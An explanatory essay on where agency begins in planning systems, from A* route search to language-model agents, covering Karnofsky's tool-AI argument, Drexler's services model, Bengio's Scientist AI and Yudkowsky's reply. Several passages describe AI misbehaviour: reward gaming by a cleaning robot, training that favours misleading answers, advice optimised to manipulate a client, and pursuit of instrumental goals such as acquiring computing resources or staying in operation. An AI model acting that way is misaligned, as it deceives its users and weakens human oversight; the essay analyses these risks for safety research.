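# Where agency begins in planning systems, from route-finding to general question answering

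## How planning systems work, from route-finders to systems that answer any question

A planning system is a computer program that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and returns one or more of them. A familiar example is the navigation app on a phone. A driver enters a destination, the app compares routes by travel time and shows the fastest on a map, and the driver follows it. Some programs can also carry out the actions they choose. A chess engine in an online game picks a move and plays it. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can answer questions on almost any subject, and with suitable software it can also send the emails and run the programs that its answer calls for.

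Researchers disagree about what changes when a program does more of the choosing and acting. Some think that at some point it becomes a different kind of thing and brings risks that a route-finder does not have. Others think these programs differ only in degree, or that the search for good plans matters more than who carries them out. In this debate, a *tool* reports its results and leaves the decision and the *execution* (carrying out the plan) to a person. An *oracle* is a system of general ability whose only outputs are answers to questions. An *agent* selects actions in pursuit of a goal, though researchers dispute exactly what that requires. Google Maps became the stock example of a tool after Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it in 2012 as a model for how AI with much broader abilities might work.

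### Searching a small map

Suppose a map shows a start S, a destination G, and two places between them, A and B. Four one-way roads join these places. S to A is 2 miles, S to B is 4, A to G is 7 and B to G is 3. The only two routes from S to G are 9 miles through A and 7 miles through B. A person can easily see which is shorter, but a program has to find out by *search*, generating options and scoring them one after another. The quantity it scores by, here miles, is its *objective*. A real road network has far too many routes to list, so it matters a lot which places the program looks at first. To *expand* a place is to follow every road out of it and record how far each neighbour is from the start by that route.

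Dijkstra (1959), in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, built up the shortest paths from the start in order of increasing length until he had the one to the goal. The method uses the fact that the first part of any shortest path is itself a shortest path. If the shortest route from S to G runs through B, it begins with the shortest route from S to B. On the small map, the program expands S and finds A at 2 miles and B at 4. A is nearest, so it expands A and finds a route to G of 9 miles. It cannot stop there, because B is only 4 miles from S and a shorter route might run through it. It expands B, finds a route to G of 7 miles and discards the 9-mile route. G is now the nearest place left, so the search ends.

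Expanding A was wasted effort, and a person with a map might have skipped it, since A is no closer to G than S is. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, found a way to use that sort of knowledge. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), ranks each place *n* by

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of the cheapest path to *n* so far and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. Their own example of an estimate is the airline distance, since no road between two cities can be shorter. Let the estimates be 6 from S, 6 from A, 3 from B and 0 at G. After expanding S, the program scores A at 2 + 6 = 8 and B at 4 + 3 = 7. It therefore expands B, and G gets a score of 7 + 0 = 7. That is the lowest score on the list, so the search ends without ever expanding A.

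| Step | Dijkstra's method (distance from S) | A* (distance from S plus estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expand S. List: A 2, B 4 | Expand S. List: B 7, A 8 |
| 2 | Expand A. List: B 4, G 9 | Expand B. List: G 7, A 8 |
| 3 | Expand B. List: G 7 | Select G and stop |
| 4 | Select G and stop | |

Skipping A is safe because no route through A can be shorter than its score of 8. The actual route through A has a length of 9. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds a shortest route if the estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. Suppose the program were about to stop at the goal with a route that is longer than necessary. Some place on the shortest route would still be on the list, with a score no higher than that route's length, so the program would have selected that place first.

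The condition matters because A* can miss the shortest route if an estimate is too high. If someone wrongly set the estimate at B to 6, B would score 10, and the program would expand A instead and return the 9-mile route. Weighted A* inflates the estimates on purpose to search faster, though the route it finds may be longer. If every estimate is zero, A* ranks places only by their distance from the start, which is what Dijkstra's method does.

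In this example the map is the *world model*, the part of a system that predicts the result of an action, such as that taking this road will bring you to B after 4 miles. The system does all of its searching inside this model. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, distinguishes this from searching in the world, as when a robot lifts cushions to look for keys. Narrowing a set of possibilities to those that score well is *optimisation*. People do it too, for example when a driver compares two routes on a paper map.

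The A* algorithm calculates a route in the same way however the route is used. According to Wikipedia's article on A*, the algorithm came out of the Shakey project, which aimed to build a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. A website can use the same algorithm to give directions to a person.

### Six systems and who does what in each

To get from a goal to a result, someone or something has to set the goal, generate options, score them, choose one, carry it out, watch what happens, and correct course.

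When A* plans a route on a fixed map, a person does most of the tasks involved. The person supplies the destination and the road costs, decides whether to follow the route, drives, and notices if a bridge is out. The plan only lists roads and leaves steering and braking to the driver, though *Acting with Reasoning*, another chapter by Poole and Mackworth, points out that a plan on a map is useful even when it does not specify every action.

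A navigation app with live traffic adds predicted travel times, which change during the trip, and reports of the car's position from the phone. If the driver misses a turn, the app searches again from the new position. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the system observes the results of its actions and corrects its course. An open-loop system acts without this feedback. Runestone Academy's *Control System Foundations* gives the example of a robot that is told to run its motors at half power for three seconds and does so even if its wheels slip. Printed directions are also open-loop, unless the reader checks them against the road. The app's loop is unusual because it depends on a person. The app monitors the car's position, but the driver steers and can ignore the new route.

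A chess engine has an exact world model, the rules of the game, but its plans depend on what its opponent does. It generates its legal moves, the possible replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and chooses a move, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the engine. After the opponent replies, it searches again, so it too works in a closed loop. The same search can be used by software that plays the chosen move in an online game, or by a grandmaster studying a position, who sees the best line the engine found and decides what to do with it.

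A chess program could also, in principle, choose well without search by mapping each position directly to a good move. A rule that maps what a system observes to what it outputs is called a *policy*. Programs can learn a policy through *reinforcement learning*, training that strengthens outputs that lead to higher reward. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, with winning as the reward, and then used what it had learned to guide a search.

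IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, is the most instructive of the six because its builders took a question-answering system and added the ability to act. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the question-answering core first generates about 200 candidate answers to a clue. A quick check then tests, among other things, whether each candidate is the right type. If the clue asks for "this planet", Earth scores very high and the moon lower. About 100 candidates get through. The system looks up passages as evidence for each one and, according to IBM Research (2010), applies over 100 analyses to that evidence. Using weights learned from about 25,000 old clues, it combines the resulting scores into a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

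Even without a game to play, this core takes over work that people used to do. Perrone (2011), in *What is Watson*, compared it with a search engine. With a search engine, the person reduces the question to two or three keywords, reads the documents, finds possible answers and weighs the evidence. With an expert question-answering system, the person asks in plain language and considers the answer and evidence it returns. In both cases the person makes the decision. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, wrote of supporting professionals in this way in health care, compliance and customer support.

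Besides knowing answers, a *Jeopardy!* contestant has to race to press a buzzer, pick the next square on the board, and bet on special clues called Daily Doubles. A wrong answer loses the value of the clue. IBM Research's *Knowing what it knows* (2011) puts Watson's default threshold for buzzing at typically 50 percent confidence. That is the break-even point, because a player with probability *p* of being right on a clue worth *v* dollars has an expected gain of *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. But maximising expected dollars is not the same as maximising the chance of winning the game, so the threshold changes with the scores and the clues remaining. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) found that the best thresholds were surprisingly aggressive for a first attempt and surprisingly conservative for a rebound, the second chance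 after an opponent's miss.

Betting worked in a similar way. IBM Research's *Watson's wagering strategies* (2011) explains that the system computed its chance of winning the game for every legal bet, from 5 dollars up to its entire score. If *V*(*x*) is the chance of winning from a score of *x*, and *p* is the chance of answering correctly, a bet of *b* at a current score of *s* is worth *pV*(*s* + *b*) + (1 − *p*)*V*(*s* − *b*). IBM estimated *V* by training on millions of simulated games against two simulated humans, whose buzzing habits and error rates matched those of real contestants. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) that Watson would bet small when it was well ahead. Watson therefore had two nested objectives. The core ranked answers by their chance of being correct, and the game strategy ranked actions by their chance of leading to a win.

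A language model that only answers questions works quite differently from A*. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, the software draws one, and the process repeats. That makes the model a policy in the sense above. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then apply reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Unlike a route-finder, which has an explicit line for miles, the finished model has no explicit line for its objective. The objective shaped the model during training, but how much of anything like a goal remains inside it is an open question. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often proposing several options and rejecting some. This looks like search, although no program keeps a list of scores. The person who asked then judges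 the answer and decides whether to act on it.

The same model can also run in a loop with other software. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025) describes today's AI agents as a general-purpose model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that help it plan, keep a memory and call outside software. When a person types in a task, the scaffolding passes it to the model with a list of functions, such as a web search and a command line. The model outputs text that names a function and its inputs, the scaffolding runs that function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output using that result. The loop repeats until the model outputs a final report or the scaffolding hits a limit. Unlike in an ordinary program, where the developer fixes the order of the steps in advance, the model's outputs determine the order here. *AI Agents That Matter*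 (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) lists this among the features that lead people to call a system more "agentic".

The person still sets the task in such a loop, but the model chooses the subgoals. Some subgoals, such as getting more computing resources or staying in operation, would help with almost any task. Researchers call these *instrumental goals*. Casper and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code, while a system that acts can do the damage directly. Companies have released many such systems since 2023.

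In the table below, "sets the goal" covers both the particular task and the objective behind it, and "chooses" means making the last decision before anything happens.

| System | Sets the goal | Generates options | Scores options | Chooses | Executes | Monitors and corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* on a map | Person | Program | Program, by cost so far plus estimate | Program returns one route; person accepts or rejects it | Person | Person |
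| Navigation app with live traffic | Driver (destination); developer (travel time as objective) | App | App, by predicted travel time | App recommends; driver decides | Driver | App reroutes; driver can overrule |
| Chess engine | Developer, from the rules of chess | Engine | Engine, by look-ahead and evaluation | Engine in a game; person in analysis | Software in an online game; person in analysis | Engine, after each reply |
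| Watson on *Jeopardy!* | IBM (win the game); the show (each clue) | Watson | Watson, by confidence and by chance of winning | Watson | Watson buzzes, answers, bets and picks squares | Watson, as scores and clues change |
| Language model answering questions | Person (question); developer (training reward) | Model | Model, by learned probabilities and written reasoning | Model settles the answer; person decides whether to use it | Person | Person, who may ask again |
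| Language model calling software in a loop | Person (task); model (subgoals); developer (training reward) | Model | Model, sometimes with outside tests | Model, within its permissions | Scaffolding, on the model's call | Model reads results; person may supervise |

### The textbook definition of an agent

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, would count all six as agents. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. For software, keystrokes and files count as perceptions, and displaying something on a screen counts as an action, so a navigation app acts when it draws a route, before the driver does anything. Poole and Mackworth's *Agents and Environments* takes a similar view. It lists both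 displaying information and steering as actions, and its examples of agents include a worm and a lamp. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a thermostat would qualify under the traditional definition.

Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this definition is broad. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", they write, but doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. The notion of an agent is "meant to be a tool for analyzing systems ...", so their definition does not settle whether a navigation app is really an agent.

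The chapter relies mostly on a narrower idea, the rational agent. A rational agent selects the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. The measure has to be chosen carefully, because a cleaning robot that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Rationality in this sense does not require a plan. In the textbook's toy world of two squares, a robot that sucks up dirt when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square is rational under suitable assumptions, even though it only follows a policy and has no search or representation of a goal.

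A further notion, *goal-directedness*, is the extent to which a goal explains a system's behaviour and the system would change that behaviour to keep reaching the goal. The two-square robot cleans up dirt wherever it lies, but once both squares are clean it keeps moving back and forth to no purpose.

The textbook's standard example of an agent that plans is a route-finder. *problem solving agents* (2018) reprints the passage, in which an agent on holiday in the Romanian city of Arad has a nonrefundable ticket for a flight out of Bucharest the next day. The agent adopts the goal of reaching Bucharest, which lets it ignore suntans and nightlife for now. It considers actions at the level of driving from town to town, because it would never get out of the car park if it planned in one-degree turns of the steering wheel. Three roads lead out of Arad and none goes straight to Bucharest, so the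 agent consults a map, searches for a path, and then drives it one leg at a time. Apart from the driving, this is the same problem as the four-place map, with more towns.

In the basic version, the agent drives open-loop, meaning that it carries out a fixed sequence of actions without looking. This works if the agent always knows where it is, the map is accurate and every action has exactly one outcome. *Solving Problems by Searching*, a set of notes on the chapter that contains the example, adds that a closed loop would be safer wherever the model might be wrong. An agent that set out for Sibiu and arrived by accident in Zerind would need a contingency plan.

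The textbook's agent executes its plan but in its simplest form does not check the results, while the navigation app constantly checks the results but executes nothing beyond its display. Which of them is better described as an agent depends on whether one cares more about execution or checking. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* favours checking. It describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, across a wide variety of environments, and it treats a car that follows hard-coded turns as a non-adaptive system. The traveller from Arad works out its own turns, unlike the hard-coded car, but if it then follows them without checking the results, it behaves in much the same way.

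## The view that reporting a plan and carrying it out differ in kind

Holden Karnofsky holds that a system becomes an agent when it executes its plan. The navigation app with live traffic is a tool by this criterion, however often it checks the car's position, because a person does the driving. The traveller from Arad is an agent once it starts driving, even if it never looks at a road sign.

Karnofsky made this argument in 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most subjects. The institute hoped to make an AGI safe by giving it carefully designed goals, an approach it called Friendly AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the part of the critique in which he complains that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent.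 One of the papers the institute relied on, by Stephen Omohundro, included having goals and acting in the world in its definition of AI.

### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which displays the best-scoring route and lets the user change the settings or ignore the route. He thinks practically all software works this way, including Google Search and the chess engine Rybka. Watson ran in what he calls "agent mode" on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores and left the speaking to someone else.

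He reduces the difference to two short sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) Using a fixed set of data, calculate which action would score highest on a chosen measure. (2) Show the user that action, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Make the same calculation. (2) Carry out the action.

On the four-place map, both versions find the 7-mile route from S to G through B. The tool version prints that route, perhaps with the 9-mile route for comparison, while the agent version sends the 7-mile route to the car.

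A category error gives a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone says that a number is heavy. Karnofsky thinks it is a category error to say that the tool version "wants" anything. The program works out which action would score highest, then displays the result. These steps, separately or together, do not direct it to bring about a high score in the world. If the driver takes the 9-mile route anyway, the program does not register a loss or try to prevent it. Such a program may misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to trick the user, because doing so would not help it carry out any of its instructions. He argues that the program is not driven by a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), though he grants that one could be fitted to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any set of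 actions.

A year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, Karnofsky had sketched how an AGI of this type might work. The program in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) turns the user's request into a scoring function and loops through all possible actions. For each one, it predicts the outcome from fixed data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if it beats the best so far. The last line reports the best action through a display like that of Google Maps. Karnofsky thought only the prediction step had to do anything people and computers couldn't already do. He expected researchers to work out how humans make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware.

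He distinguished this tool from the "Oracle AI" that the Singularity Institute sometimes discussed, which he had seen described in two ways. In one, the system has dangerous goals, and its builders trap it in a box and force it to answer questions. In the other, the builders design its goals so well that they lead it to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard as building Friendly AI. His tool has no goals to contain or make friendly. In the emails he called it "a form of Oracle", and it is one if an oracle is any general system that only outputs answers, but he adds the claim that such a system can work without goals.

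If that is right, researchers could use a tool-AGI to work on the safety of agents. It would show them its reasoning and predictions, and they could test a proposed utility function on it before anyone built an agent around that function.

### Objections that Karnofsky expected

Many people at the time expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and thought this process would inevitably lead to an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He wrote that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far, and that developers could set a self-improvement process to stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. He also argued that any program able to improve itself would probably already be powerful enough to be very useful as a tool.

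In the emails he gave a further reason. A computer can learn chess by trial and error because it can simulate chess exactly, but learning general intelligence that way would seem to need a perfect simulation of the world. He therefore expected people to write the prediction method themselves. Developers have since achieved general question answering by training large networks on existing text, a method he did not describe. They used neither a perfect simulation nor a prediction method written by people. The best-known early products were chatbots, which are closer to what he pictured than to a program that rewrites itself. But he was wrong about where the prediction method would come from, and his argument depends on people understanding that method.

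Another objection was that a system needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that his tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. People could then allow it more freedom in one area at a time, for instance by no longer reviewing certain kinds of request once these had proved reliable. This is a sensible way to run a system, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that reporting a plan and carrying it out differ in kind. A program that may run some searches unreviewed already carries out part of its own plan, and it becomes a little less like Google Maps with each review that people drop.

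Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would choose to build agents to gain power and outrace their rivals. He did not deny that this could happen. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do it was unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply counts against the Singularity Institute's research programme, but in making it he conceded that people will not necessarily stick to a safe design just because one exists.

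Tallinn pointed to a related weakness. Someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and executes the answer. In his example, the query is which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool-AGI would be "an enormously dangerous entity", mainly because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought it much less likely that people would hand it control. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, and that doing so was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. The scaffolding that companies now put around language models is a master program in Tallinn's sense, though its tasks are more benign.

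Tallinn's example does not refute Karnofsky's distinction, because a short addition to a program can still produce a different kind of system. But it does mean that the tool's safety depends on nobody making that addition.

The two also disagreed about the prediction step. Tallinn worried that the calculation might have side effects, such as tapping into additional computing resources, and that Karnofsky was using the word "prediction" to hide every problem. Karnofsky replied that comparing several actions requires estimating their consequences without performing them, as people do when they think ahead. Tallinn saw a less than 10 percent chance, and probably less than 1 percent, that the first AGI would be a tool of this type without side effects and that nobody would use it to create another type. Karnofsky thought they disagreed more because of different intuitions about how people would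 use AI and how to handle uncertainty than because of computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in 2012 that the search for plans is dangerous in itself.

### Separating the steps in a trained network

Karnofsky's central premise is that programmers can separate calculating the best action from acting on it. He said this seemed intuitively true of intelligence in general, though he was not highly confident.

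The premise holds for A* and for an ordinary chess engine, which run the same search whether a person or a machine carries out the result. Planning and execution can still be separated in a closed loop, but doing so is more tedious because a person has to approve or perform each action before the next calculation.

A network trained *end to end* is a harder case, because developers adjust the whole path from input to output at once instead of building separate parts for prediction, scoring and choice. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) contrast a chess program that explicitly searches a tree of moves with a chess network that proposes a move instantly. They describe the network's method as implicit planning. The search program has a line of code that compares the scores and keeps the highest, whereas the network computes its move through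 a long series of multiplications and additions, with no line that marks the choice.

A defender of Karnofsky can reply that the move is still only an output, which a developer can print instead of playing. Similarly, the scaffolding around a language model can display a function call and wait for approval instead of running it immediately. Execution can therefore be separated from calculation and choice even where those two have merged. This separation has practical limits. If a network steers a car by outputting a new angle many times a second, showing those angles to the passenger would not give them a usable plan. But the reply seems right for most questions people might ask a general system.

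This supports only part of Karnofsky's argument, because his tool also shows the predicted consequences of an action and the alternatives to it. A chess network may give a probability for each legal move, but it need not contain a forecast of what happens next that a developer could display. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but that explanation is another output of the same network and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

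The argument against trickery is weakened more. Karnofsky based it on finding no instruction in the program that a misleading display would serve. But if reinforcement learning rewards answers that people rate highly, it also makes misleading answers more likely when they get high ratings. Training then optimises the displayed text itself, which is not true of the route on a map. Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it so. This means nobody can rule out deception by reading a chatbot's program, as Karnofsky could with his seven or eight lines, though it does not prove that any particular chatbot deceives its users.

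Karnofsky had allowed for such an exception. He wrote that some paths to AGI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode, but that Friendliness theory would also fail on most of those paths, because nobody could design such a system's goals. This is a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, but it does not make a black box trustworthy as a tool, and today's large networks resemble a black box much more than they resemble Google Maps.

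### Limits on the task and on the combination of abilities

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines the boundary by a system's task instead of looking for one inside the program. He argues that studies of advanced AI had modeled it as a single goal-pursuing mind, although AI development mostly produces services, which are systems that perform particular tasks. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarizes his question as whether future AI might look a lot like current AI, but better.

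In this model, no single system needs to be generally intelligent, because general ability belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new ones. If people want something that no existing service can do, they use the development services to make one that can. Development services can also produce agents, but progress does not depend on agents. Even a large planning job such as engineering design consists of distinct subtasks that do not require an agent, and Drexler regards human oversight of this work as valuable rather than as an obstacle.

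Drexler accepts that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes, but argues that developers can still limit the information and resources that cross each box's boundary. This does not require restricting the system to narrow knowledge. A translation service may use very broad knowledge of the world to translate well while translation remains its only task.

Drexler also separates two ways of optimising advice. Suppose plan X would be worth 10 to a client who follows it, and plan Y would be worth 6. The client would accept X with probability 0.4 and Y with probability 0.9. A system that scores each plan by its results *if followed* recommends X. A system that scores its own messages by the results they bring about recommends Y, because its expected value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for X. The second system would also score better if it worded its message to make the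 client more likely to agree. Drexler claims that optimising for results given an action does not entail optimising to manipulate the client's decision. Karnofsky's tool needs the same property. Its prediction step has to estimate what would happen if people carried out an action, not if the program displayed it. A commenter raised this point under the reposted objection. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

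Drexler's model fits current AI less well than it fitted the AI of 2019. He thought broad capabilities were best built by combining focused ones, but developers now sell single general models that translate, write software and make plans. A user can still give such a model a bounded task, but the request and the permissions then set the limits, and these are easier to change than a specialised system's abilities. Drexler lists the risk that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, and he leaves the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour to further study.

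In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes instead drawing the line where autonomy, generality and intelligence combine in one system. A chess engine that plays online is autonomous and extremely good at chess, but it can only play chess. A language model that answers questions covers almost every subject, but a person decides what to do with the answers. A system that could do expert work in most fields and act for long periods without supervision would have all three properties.

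On this proposal, the step from reporting to executing matters most when a system is already general and highly capable. That seems right, since few people worry that a robot vacuum cleaner carries out its own plan. But the proposal lacks the sharp difference Karnofsky found between two instruction sets. Autonomy, generality and intelligence are all matters of degree, so someone has to decide how much of each is too much.

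### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues try to remove goals from the calculation as well as from the execution. They think dangerous agency rests on three "pillars". *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *intelligence* is its ability to acquire and use knowledge, and *goal-directedness* is its preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match the observed frequencies of its categories is not goal-directed, but it would be if its developers arbitrarily gave one category double weight. They argue that removing any one pillar would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance would be giving probabilities.

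It has two parts. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2<sup>−length in bits</sup> × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories that fit the data therefore count for most, and ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024 unless they improve the fit. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates how probable *Y* is. In principle it averages over all the theories:

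*P*(*Y* given *X*) = sum over theories of (weight of the theory × probability of *Y* given *X* under that theory)

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and a proposed action has a 40 percent chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The answer is 20 percent. An ordinary network might settle on the harmless theory and report no danger. Since there are far too many theories to list, the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the sum, partly on synthetic examples from the world model.

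The design also treats "someone wrote this sentence" and "this sentence is true" as separate claims. The data establish only the first. The sentence's truth and the writer's intentions are both possible causes of its being written. Bengio and colleagues hope this separation will produce a system that estimates what is true instead of imitating what people say.

Their main argument that such a system is not an agent is that it has no choice. Given the data and the starting weights, every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effects on the world. Developers would train it on a fixed set of data, with no reward for real-world outcomes, and it would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if its answer were deleted unread, which would remove the answer's influence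 from the prediction.

A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than today's leading models. They also acknowledge that the risks of instrumental goals could return if people ask the system for plans of action. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, executing the answers, and feeding back what happened. Tallinn described the same arrangement fourteen years earlier, with a master program. As a defence, Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers for harm, together with laws and security measures, since they do not think technical solutions are enough.

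One intended use of Scientist AI is far from what Karnofsky proposed. The system could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would violate some plausible reading of the safety rules. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, software blocks the action without a person's approval, so by Karnofsky's criterion the guardrail as a whole executes something. Bengio and colleagues can still call the predictor non-agentic, because their criterion is whether it has preferences about outcomes, and people set the threshold.

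In June 2025, TIME reported that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). An overview in LawZero's list of publications states the principle behind it, that understanding, however deep, "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a model built on statements that are demonstrably true or false, such as that humans breathe oxygen or that the earth is flat.

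In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with a new mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. The developers were arguing for their own design, which they had not finished building. Later that month the chip maker Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) called essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

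## The view that the search for plans matters more than who carries them out

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that a general version of Google Maps would need nearly the same parts as an agent and would share many of its dangers. He left open whether such a system might still be the best thing to build, but rejected the idea that people who worked on the safety of agents would have nothing to contribute to it. He compared this idea to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. In later debates he went further, arguing that the danger lies in the search for plans itself and that it matters much less whether a machine or a person carries them out.

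### Four missing parts

Yudkowsky pointed out that a system like the one Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn would need four parts whose workings nobody had described:

- understanding what the user wants
- predicting the consequences of an action
- finding a good plan without trying every possible one
- explaining the plan to the user

An agent also needs the first three. Karnofsky's sketch has no search method, because his program tries everything. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, and a computer checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

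Real programs therefore take shortcuts, and the shortcut can change the answer. Yudkowsky's example is weighted A*, the faster version that inflates the estimates. It ranks each place by

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *w* × *h*(*n*)

where *w* is a weight greater than 1. Take the four-place map again, where the route through A is 9 miles and the route through B is 7. Keep the estimate of 3 at B, but let the estimate at A be only 1, which is still below the true remaining distance of 7. Ordinary A* scores A at 2 + 1 = 3 and B at 4 + 3 = 7. It expands A and finds the 9-mile route, then expands B because 7 is less than 9, and so returns the 7-mile route. With a weight of 2, A scores 2 + 2 = 4 and B scores 4 + 6 = 10. The program again expands A and finds the 9-mile route, but now it stops there, because 9 is less than 10.

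Both programs use the same map, objective and estimates. If the estimates never exceed the true remaining distances, weighted A* still guarantees a route at most *w* times as long as the shortest, where *w* is the weight. Let the shortest route have length *C*. Until the program reaches the goal by that route, the list contains some place on it whose distance so far and estimate add up to at most *C*. The weight multiplies only the estimate, so that place's score is at most *w* × *C*. The program always selects the place with the lowest score, so it cannot stop with a route longer than *w* × *C*. In the example, the limit is 14 miles.

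Yudkowsky concluded that what a powerful planner proposes depends on both its objective and which plans its search method finds easily. A person can work out by hand which plans those are on a map with four places, but nobody could do so for a general system.

Yudkowsky's other example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but there is no perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing code that searches in a way human brains cannot. He argued that copying the human method of prediction, as Karnofsky had proposed, would therefore not be enough. To outdo people at such problems, a system would have to be able to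 do original computer science research and write its own code.

Some readers objected at the time that Google Maps finds good routes without doing research or writing code. They also pointed out that automated theorem provers had produced results that people had not, again without humanlike research. They thought Yudkowsky had considered only the most extreme tools.

The objection is correct about Google Maps, so searching for plans is not always dangerous. The danger depends largely on how strong and general the search is. But Karnofsky offered Google Maps as a model for AGI, and a working route-finder is weak evidence that an AGI could be as simple.

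Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software works like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory without asking the user, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs execute orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how much software works by showing them things, because that is the software they mostly notice. This makes it less likely that developers will stick to tools by default, but it has little bearing on whether planners are dangerous, since automatic memory management is harmless.

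### How explanations bring the user into the objective

Google Maps can explain a route by drawing it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no comparable way to explain a move. A full explanation of a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a score at the end of each. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* describes a scenario in which users have taken a dozen such answers on faith and now want to require that every plan be understandable.

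To add that requirement, developers need a way to score explanations. They could measure how closely the user's beliefs match reality after the user reads the explanation. But the objective would then cover the user's state of mind as well as the plan, and the system could raise its score by changing either the beliefs or the reality.

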